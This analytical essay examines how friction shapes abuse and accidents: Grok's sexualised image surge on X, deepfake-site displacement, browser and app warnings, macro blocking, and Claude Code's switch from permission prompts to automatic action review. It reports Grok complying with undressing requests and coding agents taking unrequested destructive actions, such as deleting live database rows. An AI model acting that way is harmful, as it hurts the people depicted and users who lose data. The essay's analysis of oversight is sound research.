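AI image abuse dates from at least December 2017, when Reddit users began putting celebrities' faces into pornography. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how the tools have become easier to use since then. Early face-swapping programs required a lot of technical skill and gave uneven results. DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, had more than 95,000 active users. Such apps have since become a multi-million-dollar business, and someone with no technical knowledge can now get an image within minutes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of 20 commercial undressing websites, which found that the sites required little more than a photograph and a click.

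Cui and colleagues think that easier tools have also changed who the victims are. They studied a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where people ask others to make sexual images for them. Of the 24,105 AI-made images and videos they identified in early 2026, 55.8 per cent showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research. A shift in this direction is plausible, since most people who want to humiliate a classmate or a colleague are not programmers. But part of the gap is probably because some of the earlier research studied MrDeepfakes, a site that allowed only celebrities as targets.

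One-click tools were therefore on sale well before X offered anything similar. Their customers had to find a site, pay, upload a photograph and post the result somewhere. On X, a user could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot made by X's parent company xAI, to alter it. This was free, and Grok's account posted the new image publicly, often beneath the victim's post.

### The surge on X

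In August 2025, xAI introduced a "spicy mode" that let Grok make adult content on its own website. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), requests for Grok's account on X to undress people grew throughout December. The Independent reports that on 29 December X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. Two days later Elon Musk, who controls both companies, posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body. X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January (reports differ), and on 14 January it announced that Grok's account would stop producing images of real people in revealing clothing.

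The main count comes from the New York Times report *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), which used data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many. Output rose to nearly 600,000 images a day, according to another version of the report, The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*.

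Many of these images were not sexual, and four analyses reached very different estimates of the share that were. The Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to find sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, used AI to classify a random sample of 20,000 images. For *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, looked for images of people in "minimal attire". Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a 24-hour count by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher.

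| Researchers | Period | What they counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| The New York Times | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Oh | One day in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% |

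Applying the Times' share to all the images gives at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's calculation, in which 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images were sexualised. At that rate, about three million of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days were sexualised. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests about 23,000 in total. Allowing for random sampling error, the overall sexualised share would be within about a percentage point of 65%, and the number of sexualised images of children would be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

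The definition used affects the estimates far more than sampling does. CCDH counted images of anyone in swimwear or underwear, so its total includes pictures like Musk's own. Neither estimate measures how many of the people shown had consented, but victims' complaints and the many replies to other people's posts suggest that many had not.

The total number of images rose fourteenfold, but sexualised images rose by the same factor only if their share stayed the same, which it may have. In the AI Forensics sample, 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire were women, so women in minimal attire appeared in roughly 43 per cent of images, close to the Times' 41 per cent for the following week. But that sample includes the first two days of the surge, which may have supplied most of its images. The share in mid-December could have been much lower, in which case sexualised images rose more than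 fourteenfold.

### Were the images additional?

Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on X. According to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), the five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. If 79 is their combined output, X produced 85 times as many. If it is the average for each site, X produced 17 times as many as all five combined. Either way, at most about 6 per cent of the images on X could have come from people who would otherwise have posted on those sites. The rest were additional, at least among publicly visible images.

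An undressing app gives its images to the customer, who may never publish them, and nobody has counted how many of these private images people make. Some of Grok's users may previously have paid for such an app. Even if they only switched tools, the images they made on X were public instead of private.

The images on X were also milder on average than those on specialist sites. Conger and colleagues compare them with MrDeepfakes, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people. A bikini picture is less explicit than a pornographic video, but it can still do serious harm when the victim's friends and followers see it. Harm therefore rose less than the number of images did, and how much less depends on how one weighs explicitness against publicity.

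### What caused the surge

AI's growing capability is an unlikely explanation. Undressing apps had been able to make more explicit images for years, yet the public output of specialist sites was tiny by comparison. Something about how X offered the tool must have mattered. Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, told the Times that earlier tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. He is probably right, but those are three separate differences, and price was a fourth. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that X had offered the feature free, with daily limits.

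The timing of the surge isn't clear evidence that the editing feature caused it. The Times counted images posted by Grok's account, which users could already get by tagging the account in a reply. The count may leave out images that people made with the new feature without involving Grok's account. If so, much of the surge came from tagging the account, which took as many steps on 31 December as it had a week earlier.

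The published totals also give little information about the two days between the feature's launch and Musk's posts. CCDH's 4.6 million images cover 29 December to 8 January, and the Times' 4.4 million start on 31 December. The difference is about 200,000 images for 29 and 30 December, or 100,000 a day. The average over the nine days to 30 December was 35,000 a day, so output may have jumped as soon as the feature appeared. But the totals come from different counts, and a discrepancy of 4 or 5 per cent between them would account for the whole difference.

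Musk's posts probably told millions of people that the tool existed, which saved them the effort of finding one. They probably also presented altering people's clothes as a joke that the platform's owner enjoyed, much as a default can imply that a choice is normal. Each new image then advertised the tool to everyone who saw it. In the equation for the spread of new products, this would appear as a high value of $q$, the influence of existing users. A tool that delivered its images privately would have spread more slowly, even if it took the same number of clicks to use.

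Grok's permissive rules also mattered. AI Forensics found that Grok complied with simple requests, so users did not have to get round any safeguard. By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10 per cent. X had kept its audience and paying users could still use the tool easily, so new safeguards most likely caused the fall. An easy-to-use tool evidently produces much less abuse if it refuses most abusive requests.

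The fourteenfold rise is therefore closer to an upper limit on the combined effect of a free tool, lax rules, a huge audience and an owner's encouragement than to a good estimate of what an editing button does by itself. Nobody can calculate an effort elasticity from it either, because the price was already zero and nobody measured how long an edit took before and after the button appeared.

### What the paid limit did

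The limit on non-paying users is a better test of effort than the launch, because it raised the price to $8 a month while the audience stayed the same. It also required payment details, which could make users easier to identify. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that this requirement was a weak deterrent because users could give false details and use temporary payment methods.

Conger and colleagues report that the limit significantly reduced the number of images. The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash* attributes to Oh a later count of about 1,500 harmful images an hour, or 60 per cent of Grok's public output. This count is second-hand, so it deserves less trust than her earlier one. If both counts are right, harmful images fell by 78 per cent.

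That is almost exactly what one would expect if the limit had stopped everyone who wasn't already paying. AI Forensics found that verified users, who pay X a subscription, accounted for 22 per cent of Grok's images before the limit and virtually all of them after it. Twenty-two per cent of 6,700 is about 1,500. On this reading, existing subscribers carried on as before, and hardly anyone else paid $8 to keep making images.

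The match may be a coincidence, though. Oh's figures imply that Grok was producing about 1,200 other images an hour before the limit and 1,000 after it, a fall of only 15 per cent. A payment barrier should have stopped non-paying users from making harmless images too. Harmful images fell by more, which suggests that something else was discouraging people from making them. French authorities had opened an investigation on 2 January, Musk had threatened consequences for illegal content on 3 January, and the craze may have been fading anyway.

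Public counts also exaggerate how much image-making stopped. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the barrier "pretty leaky", and Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* confirmed that people without a subscription could still edit images on X by other routes. Grok's separate app also remained free. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok in mid-January and found that the overwhelming majority of the content was sexual or nude. Some users presumably moved from public replies to these private routes, which is less harmful because a private image doesn't humiliate anyone until somebody shares it.

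### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes grew because Reddit banned its own main deepfake community in February 2018 and many of the members moved to the new site, where they shared videos and got technical help. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes shut down, saying that an essential service provider had stopped serving it.

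Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as one event and looked at what happened on three other sites: 4chan and two that they call Website A and Website B. They needed an estimate of how much activity there would have been without the event. For this they used a synthetic control, a weighted average of other forums that the event should not have affected. The comparison forums were other kinds of pornography on the same site. The estimated effect in week $t$ is:

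$$\text{gap}_t = Y_t - \sum_j w_j X_{jt}$$

Here $Y_t$ is the number of posts in the deepfake forum, $X_{jt}$ is the number in comparison forum $j$, and the weights $w_j$ are zero or more and add up to one. The researchers chose weights that made the weighted average track the deepfake forum's posts as closely as possible before the event. The difference between the two after the event is the estimated effect.

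Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each comparison forum, as though it had been the event's target, and ranked the forums by how sharply each departed from its synthetic version. A deepfake forum would rank first of 27 by chance about one time in 27.

| Site and measure | Average weekly gap over 23 weeks | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
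| Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, newly active contributors of such posts | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, posts on the request board | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

Some of these increases are large. Website A's deepfake forum averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole study, and 4chan's request board averaged roughly 10,000. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86 per cent were requests for sexual deepfakes, often of girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

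Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the event mainly moved activity to other sites. Their data support the weaker claim that it caused no visible fall on these three sites. The comparison forums contain pornography made without AI, so anything that boosted AI images in general would widen the gap between them and the three sites, as the closure might. Image and video models were improving and getting cheaper throughout 2025. Ranking the forums doesn't solve this problem, because none of the comparison forums would have benefited from better AI.

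The timing also makes the cause uncertain. Posts on Website A began to diverge from the expected level in mid-March, more than a month before the vote. The researchers suggest that users were anticipating the law or reacting to a 16 March deadline for British online safety rules. When they moved the event to that date in their analysis, the break in the data became much sharper. A new AI tool released around then could have had the same effect. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so the rise in posts there coincided with users returning. On Website B, the two tags most closely tied to real people showed no clear change, and the "AI-generated" tag can include images of people who don't exist.

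MrDeepfakes also seems to have had too few contributors to account for the growth. Over its seven years, 1,880 people posted images or videos there, averaging about 130 posts a week in total. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week and about 2,600 extra contributors over the 23 weeks, though someone who stopped posting for two months and then returned could be counted twice. Many more people visited MrDeepfakes than posted on it, and some may have started posting elsewhere after it closed, but most of the increase would probably have happened without the closure.

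The number of people who moved is unknown because the researchers could not follow individuals between sites. It is harder to estimate the number because Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, removed models that imitated real people at about the same time, in May 2025. According to *It Takes a Forum* (2026), mentions of tools and other resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August. This looks like committed users replacing what they had lost, and some of 4chan's extra requests may have come from people who could no longer make the images themselves.

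### Casual users and committed ones

The two events are consistent if casual users stop when a tool becomes harder to use and committed users find another way. On this explanation, many people on X made a sexualised image because the tool was readily available, and they stopped when it cost $8. The people on deepfake forums had already made some effort to get there, so losing one site made little difference to them. Cui and colleagues found that a small group of active producers kept the 4chan board going, one of whom made 780 of the items in the six-week sample. The influencer Ashley St. Clair, a target of the abuse on X, told Nolan that many of the accounts responsible were already paying subscribers. The explanation would also agree with the crime-prevention reviews, which found that displacement was usually only partial.

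The counts show that public images on X multiplied and then fell, and that posting on three deepfake sites did not fall after MrDeepfakes closed. A difference in commitment between the two groups of people is an inference, and the available substitutes could explain the same pattern without it. Larger free sites were easy to find through a search when MrDeepfakes closed, whereas after X restricted Grok's replies, no other tool would post an altered picture directly beneath a stranger's photograph. The same person might have stopped after X's restriction but moved to another site after MrDeepfakes closed.

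The companies' account records could distinguish between these explanations. xAI could check how many of the non-paying users who made sexualised images before the limit later subscribed, switched to Grok's app or stopped. If most stopped even though the free app could make the same kind of images, commitment would be the better explanation. The European Commission has ordered X to keep its documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026, so regulators may be able to ask for these records.

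*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the European Union's ban on AI undressing tools took effect in early December 2026. Unlike the closure of MrDeepfakes, the ban targets the tools that make the images. It provides another test of whether added effort mainly deters casual users. If it does, the number of Europeans using such tools for the first time should fall sharply, while posting on the established forums should barely change.

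## Warnings and secure defaults in computer security

People also cause harm by accident, for example by opening an infected attachment or typing a password into a fake website. Requiring more effort can prevent these mistakes only by helping people notice the danger or by making the dangerous option harder to reach by accident. It can't deter people from mistakes they don't intend to make.

A warning leaves the user to decide whether to go on. A countdown or an extra click only slows the user down. A secure default blocks the dangerous action without requiring a decision, so people who do nothing are safe. These measures should affect mistakes differently. A waiting period may give an angry handgun buyer time to calm down, but a user who wrongly believes a file is safe won't stop believing it just because a few seconds have passed. A delay protects a well-meaning user only if they use it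 to check what they are about to do.

### How often people ignore browser warnings

Browsers warn people about sites that spread malware and about phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. They also warn people when a site can't prove its identity with a valid certificate, which may mean that someone is intercepting the connection. Laboratory studies had suggested that people ignore most of these warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested this outside the laboratory with 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to people who had agreed to share data.

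| Warning | Firefox: clicked through | Clicks needed | Chrome: clicked through | Clicks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 1 | 23.2% | 2 |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 1 | 18.0% | 2 |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 3 | 70.2% | 1 |

People obeyed five of the six warnings most of the time. In one of the earlier laboratory studies, 80 per cent of participants clicked through a Firefox certificate warning much like the one in the table. But nearly half of the participants said afterwards they had felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

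Malware and phishing warnings are nearly always right, so clicking through them is usually a mistake. Certificate warnings often have a harmless cause, such as a badly configured server, and ignoring a warning in those cases does no damage. Technical skill did not make people more likely to heed warnings. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 35 per cent of phishing warnings, compared with 9 per cent on Windows, although Linux gives no protection against phishing.

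Akhawe and Felt doubt that friction explains the gap between the browsers' certificate warnings, although getting past Firefox's took three clicks and getting past Chrome's took one. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings needed more clicks than Firefox's, yet people went through them more often. About 85 per cent of the Firefox users who reached the last step of the certificate warning completed it. Perhaps people decide once, and then click as often as they have to. This evidence is fairly weak, because the browsers' warnings also looked different, and anyone who reached the last step had already shown that they wanted to go on.

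Part of the gap comes from what the browsers counted. Chrome's figures left out some important sites, such as Google and PayPal, where it did not let users past certificate errors. This could explain up to 15 of the 37 points, if users would always have turned back at those sites. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one suspect site but visits a second one nine times. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings, or 50 per cent, and Chrome nine in ten, or 90 per cent. The risk is the same in both browsers, so the click-through rate is a poor guide to the number of accidents.

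The browsers also differed when a trusted site carried something dangerous, such as an advert from a malicious address. Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, which people may not have believed because they trusted the site. Firefox silently blocked the dangerous part and showed the rest, so its users didn't have to judge the risk. Akhawe and Felt think this difference is why Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings varied between 11 and 25 per cent from week to week, while Firefox's hardly changed.

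### Redesigning the certificate warning

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google then tried to improve Chrome's certificate warning. The team rewrote the text without jargon and changed the layout. They made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue until users clicked "Advanced". For a month, Chrome showed different versions of the warning to small groups of people who were testing its pre-release editions.

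| Text | Layout | Turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording barely changed the share of warnings that people obeyed, but the new layout raised it by 26 percentage points. When Chrome adopted the grey version for everyone, the share rose from 37 to 62 per cent, and it was still 61 per cent several months later.

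People obeyed the new warning without understanding it much better. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers. Of the people shown the new text, 49 per cent chose correctly, compared with 38 per cent of those shown the old text. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. The layout seems to have worked somewhat like a default, by showing which choice the browser's makers recommended.

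The redesign changed the colours and added a click at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the 26 points came from friction. Felt and colleagues put the effect of hurdles like the extra click at 2 to 15 per cent, depending on how complicated the hurdles are. The researchers also couldn't tell real attacks from false alarms. If most of the extra people who turned back were facing a misconfigured server, the redesign kept them from visiting a harmless site and prevented few accidents.

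### What repetition does to attention

Most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, which may be why the new design kept its effect. People do show signs of habituation to more frequent warnings. In Akhawe and Felt's data, the most common certificate error made up 56 per cent of Chrome's certificate warnings, and people clicked through it 82 per cent of the time. Expired certificates made up 18 per cent, and people clicked through those warnings 57 per cent of the time and took longer to decide. But an expired certificate may also surprise people more, because the site used to work.

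An experiment can separate the effect of repetition from that of the type of error. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), 102 students used their own phones to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. The apps came from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time, and had warned that they might lose course credit if they didn't.

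At the start, students rejected 87 per cent of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55 per cent, while those who saw warnings whose colours, layout or animation kept changing rejected 76 per cent.

Fading attention seems to explain much of the decline. Nothing bad happened to students in either group who installed a forbidden app, yet the decline was 11 points in the group with changing warnings and 32 points in the other. Some of the decline may still have been sensible learning, since the students had reason to conclude that the warnings didn't matter. In a companion study, 15 people looked at warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. Their brains responded less to repeated warnings and their eyes rested on fewer places, though both measures partly recovered overnight. A break seems to have helped the students too. In the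 researchers' model, a day or more without warnings roughly doubled the odds of rejecting a forbidden app, but this estimate is imprecise.

Getting used to one kind of message can also make people less likely to heed another. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. Half saw a security message after the first picture, and the rest saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 routine notices about their score. One of the security messages looked much like the notices and requested access to the user's location. The reported odds imply that about 25 per cent of people agreed to it after the first picture, and about 46 per cent after the routine notices. Agreement to install a browser add-on, requested in a message that also resembled the notices, showed a smaller and less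 certain rise.

Acceptances did not rise for two messages that looked different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros. With about 60 people in each group and few acceptances to begin with, the experiment could have missed a modest rise. Tiredness does not seem to explain the results, because people responded no faster to a picture of a yellow duck when it appeared fifteenth than when it appeared first. They may simply have learned where to click to get on with a task that had a ten-second limit. A later paper by the same team, also called *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports the same kind of carry-over in two field experiments and a brain-scan study. Changing how the warnings looked or how people had to respond to them reduced the carry-over.

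### How much effort people will spend on security

A person may also notice a warning or a rule, understand it and decide that it isn't worth the trouble. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the burden a rule placed on them personally against what they got from it. The researchers concluded that people accept a limited amount of this burden, the "compliance budget", and then start to skip rules or work around them. They advise employers to manage it like a financial budget and use it where compliance matters most.

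An employee might tolerate ten minutes of security work a day. If her computer makes her log in again 20 times, at 30 seconds each, those logins use up the ten minutes. When the company then asks her to spend two minutes encrypting customer files, she sends them unencrypted, even though encryption would have protected more than the logins did. She may also find a way to stop the computer from locking.

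Seventeen interviews can't show that such a budget exists as a fixed amount. Perhaps people judge each rule separately, and dropping a pointless login wouldn't make anyone encrypt files. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, points to conflict between security and productive work, but such conflict fits either account. A company could test the idea by removing a routine check at half of its offices and seeing whether people there follow the remaining rules more often.

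A warning that keeps changing its appearance holds people's attention, but it also requires more of it each time. This could make things worse if people are skipping security steps because they are tired of them.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users are often right to reject security advice, because it protects them from the direct cost of an attack but demands effort that costs them far more. In an invented example, a precaution takes one minute a day, or about six hours a year. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $90. If the attack hits one user in 100 each year and costs each victim $500, the average loss is $5 per user. Even if the precaution always worked, it would cost the user 18 times what it saved.

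One reply is that a careless user also harms other people. An attacker who gets into an employee's laptop may reach the whole company through it, and an infected home computer can send spam to strangers. If each successful attack in the example costs others another $10,000, the average loss rises from $5 to $105, and the $90 precaution is worth taking overall. But the user still pays $90 to save $5 of her own money, so she has no financial reason to take it, and more advice is unlikely to change that. The company could pay for her time or find a protection that doesn't need her effort.

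### Blocking macros by default

*Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) recommends secure defaults because users then need to make an effort only to do something unsafe. Microsoft made such a change to its Office programs. Macros are small programs inside documents, and for years criminals had emailed documents with malicious macros and persuaded people to click a button that ran them. In October 2021 and February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would block two types of macro by default, including those in files from the internet. To run one, people would have to click through to further information and unblock it.

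Attackers responded by cutting their use of macros by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022, according to *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) by Proofpoint, a company that tracks malicious email. Computer Weekly gives the underlying numbers for the more common type of macro as just under 70 email campaigns in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022.

The attackers also moved to other kinds of file. Campaigns using Windows shortcuts and container files, which bundle other files together, rose by 175 per cent over the same period, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*. The number using shortcuts rose by 1,675 per cent, according to Information Security Buzz, but without a starting number, that could mean a rise from 4 campaigns to 71. Attackers later tried files from OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking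 program, and a news report reposted by CISO2CISO counts more than 120 such campaigns within a few months. Proofpoint's researchers doubted that any one method would last as long as macros had.

These figures are incomplete evidence about accidents because they count campaigns, not the people who fell for them. The new files may have fooled fewer people, since office workers receive spreadsheets every day but rarely a disk image, or they may have fooled more, since they got round the new block. The timing also leaves it unclear how much of the shift Microsoft's changes caused. Microsoft announced them months before it began to introduce them in 2022, so some attackers probably moved in anticipation, and others may have moved for unrelated reasons. The closest comparison among the crime studies is the British steering lock, which protected new cars while thieves turned to old ones.

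The default also inconvenienced legitimate users. In July 2022 Microsoft withdrew the block after some customers complained, then quickly restored it when security experts objected. People who never used macros were unaffected, but a company whose accounts depended on them had new work to do. If such a company responds by turning the protection off for all its staff, they are no safer than before.

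### When more prompts mean more accidents

A prompt prevents an accident only if it appears before the dangerous action and the user then stops:

$$\text{share of dangerous actions caught} = \text{coverage} \times \text{attention}$$

Coverage is the share of dangerous actions that trigger a prompt, and attention is the share of those prompts at which the user stops. Adding prompts raises coverage but tends to lower attention, so the product can rise and then fall. Suppose a program takes 100 actions a day, one of them dangerous, and can rank the actions fairly well by risk. These numbers are invented:

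| Prompts a day | Coverage | Attention | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Here, going from 100 prompts to one makes the program both easier to use and much safer. Removing the last prompt makes it easier still but lets every dangerous action through. The result depends on the ranking, because a rare prompt helps only if it tends to appear when an action is dangerous. If the program chose its one prompt at random, coverage would be 1 per cent and the program would catch less than 1 per cent of dangerous actions, so asking about everything would be safer.

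The measured loss of attention is smaller than the loss in this table. Students in the app-store experiment saw about 71 warnings each, and those whose warnings never changed went from rejecting 87 per cent of forbidden apps to rejecting 55 per cent. If showing fewer warnings had kept the rate at 87 per cent, students would have rejected more forbidden apps overall only if the remaining warnings still covered at least 63 per cent of those apps. Habituation on that scale is a reason to drop prompts that rarely matter, but not to drop most prompts without checking which ones matter.

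Routine prompts could be worse than this calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, they may weaken other warnings, as the score notices did in the Batman experiment, where people who had seen no notices made safer choices. Second, more than a third of the students' warnings concerned a forbidden app, so the students had frequent reason to read them. People are probably much less attentive when almost every prompt is harmless, as it is for most users who approve an AI agent's actions one by one.

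## Accidents when coding agents ask permission less often

A programmer working with an AI agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day. Claude Code required users to approve actions by default until August 2026, when Anthropic changed the default so that software reviews each action instead. This made the agent easier to use without making the model more capable, so it is a good case for studying whether ease of use causes accidents, although the change also replaced one protection with another.

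### Who can stop a mistake

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, under the old default, Claude Code showed a permission prompt before it ran a command or changed a file. Users who tired of this could grant standing permissions, which let the agent take certain actions without asking, or choose full bypass, which turns off every prompt. In auto mode, the new default, software reviews each action in the user's place, lets it go ahead if it seems safe and blocks it if it seems harmful. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user.

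Many Claude Code users had given up much of the protection of permission prompts before auto mode became the default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let commands run without a prompt by June 2026, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts.

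The new default took effect on 14 August for individual and team subscribers. Those who had already chosen a different setting kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps, so the change now also affects people who don't program.

### Anthropic's evidence

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be right, but careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude shows them for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse, though they have more reasons to reject a plan, which can be safe and still not be what they wanted.

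Anthropic measured attention to permission prompts more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent).

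Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits the earlier research on habituation, but fading attention during the session explains only a small part of the failure, since testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even at the start. If fresh users can't stop more than 17 per cent, showing them fewer prompts would barely help. Perhaps the testers had already learned to click through prompts in their own work.

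Human approval also added little protection beyond auto mode. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

These figures come from the company that sells the product, and they support a change that makes it more convenient. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no personal files to lose. Developers with their own files at risk might do much better than 13.6 per cent, just as people heeded browser warnings more often outside the laboratory.

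Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious the harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live business database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

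The way sessions were flagged could account for the whole gap, because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose there are 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, and six in each group have a serious accident. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including every session with an accident, the share of flagged sessions with a serious accident would be 6.3 per cent for manual and 2.4 per cent for automatic, even though the accident rates are equal. This could happen if, for example, a session could be flagged for a dangerous attempt that the check blocked.

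Users also chose their own mode at the time, and some kept manual approval for their riskiest work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto says he switches out of auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because more is at stake in them.

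### Working out the effect

The experiment's catch rates give a rough estimate of how a change in permissions affects the number of dangerous commands that run:

$$\frac{\text{commands run after}}{\text{commands run before}} = \frac{1 - \text{new catch rate}}{1 - \text{old catch rate}} \times \text{growth in use}$$

With manual approval, 86.4 per cent of dangerous commands get through. Removing the prompts without replacing them lets all of them through, which is 1.16 times as many. If people also use the agent 25 per cent more, the number rises to 1.45 times the original. Most of that rise comes from the extra use, because the prompts stopped only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

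By contrast, replacing the prompts with the automatic check reduces accidents by about 84 per cent, even though the agent becomes easier to use and people use it 25 per cent more. The check lets through 11 per cent of dangerous commands, compared with 86.4 per cent under the prompts, so the number that run is (0.11/0.864) × 1.25, or 0.16 times what it was.

The 25 per cent comes from Anthropic's report that, among team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users ship about that many more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted to a project). The calculation treats 25 per cent more finished work as 25 per cent more exposure. The true increase could be smaller, because keen programmers may have adopted auto mode first and would have produced more anyway. It could also be much larger, because the hours that agents spend working may have grown by far more than 25 per cent.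 Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and one engineer at the self-driving company Nuro usually has three or four sessions running at once. Still, use would have to grow nearly eightfold before the check let through as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

The calculation also assumes that every dangerous command used to trigger a prompt, that agents attempt dangerous commands as often as before, and that the average damage stays the same. The standing permissions make the first assumption doubtful. If only half of dangerous commands had triggered a prompt, people would have stopped about 7 per cent of the total, and removing the prompts would have had an even smaller effect.

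The biggest uncertainty is how many dangerous commands real users catch. Participants in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, were far more attentive than Anthropic's testers. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and buying things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who reviewed each action separately blocked about 60 per cent of those seven. However, judging the actions was their whole task, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get some coding done.

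This table repeats the calculation for different levels of attention, with 25 per cent more use and a check that stops 89 per cent:

| Share of dangerous commands that users stop | Prompts removed, nothing added | Prompts replaced by the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 1.32 times | 0.14 times |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 1.45 times | 0.16 times |
| 60% (Yan's participants) | 3.1 times | 0.34 times |
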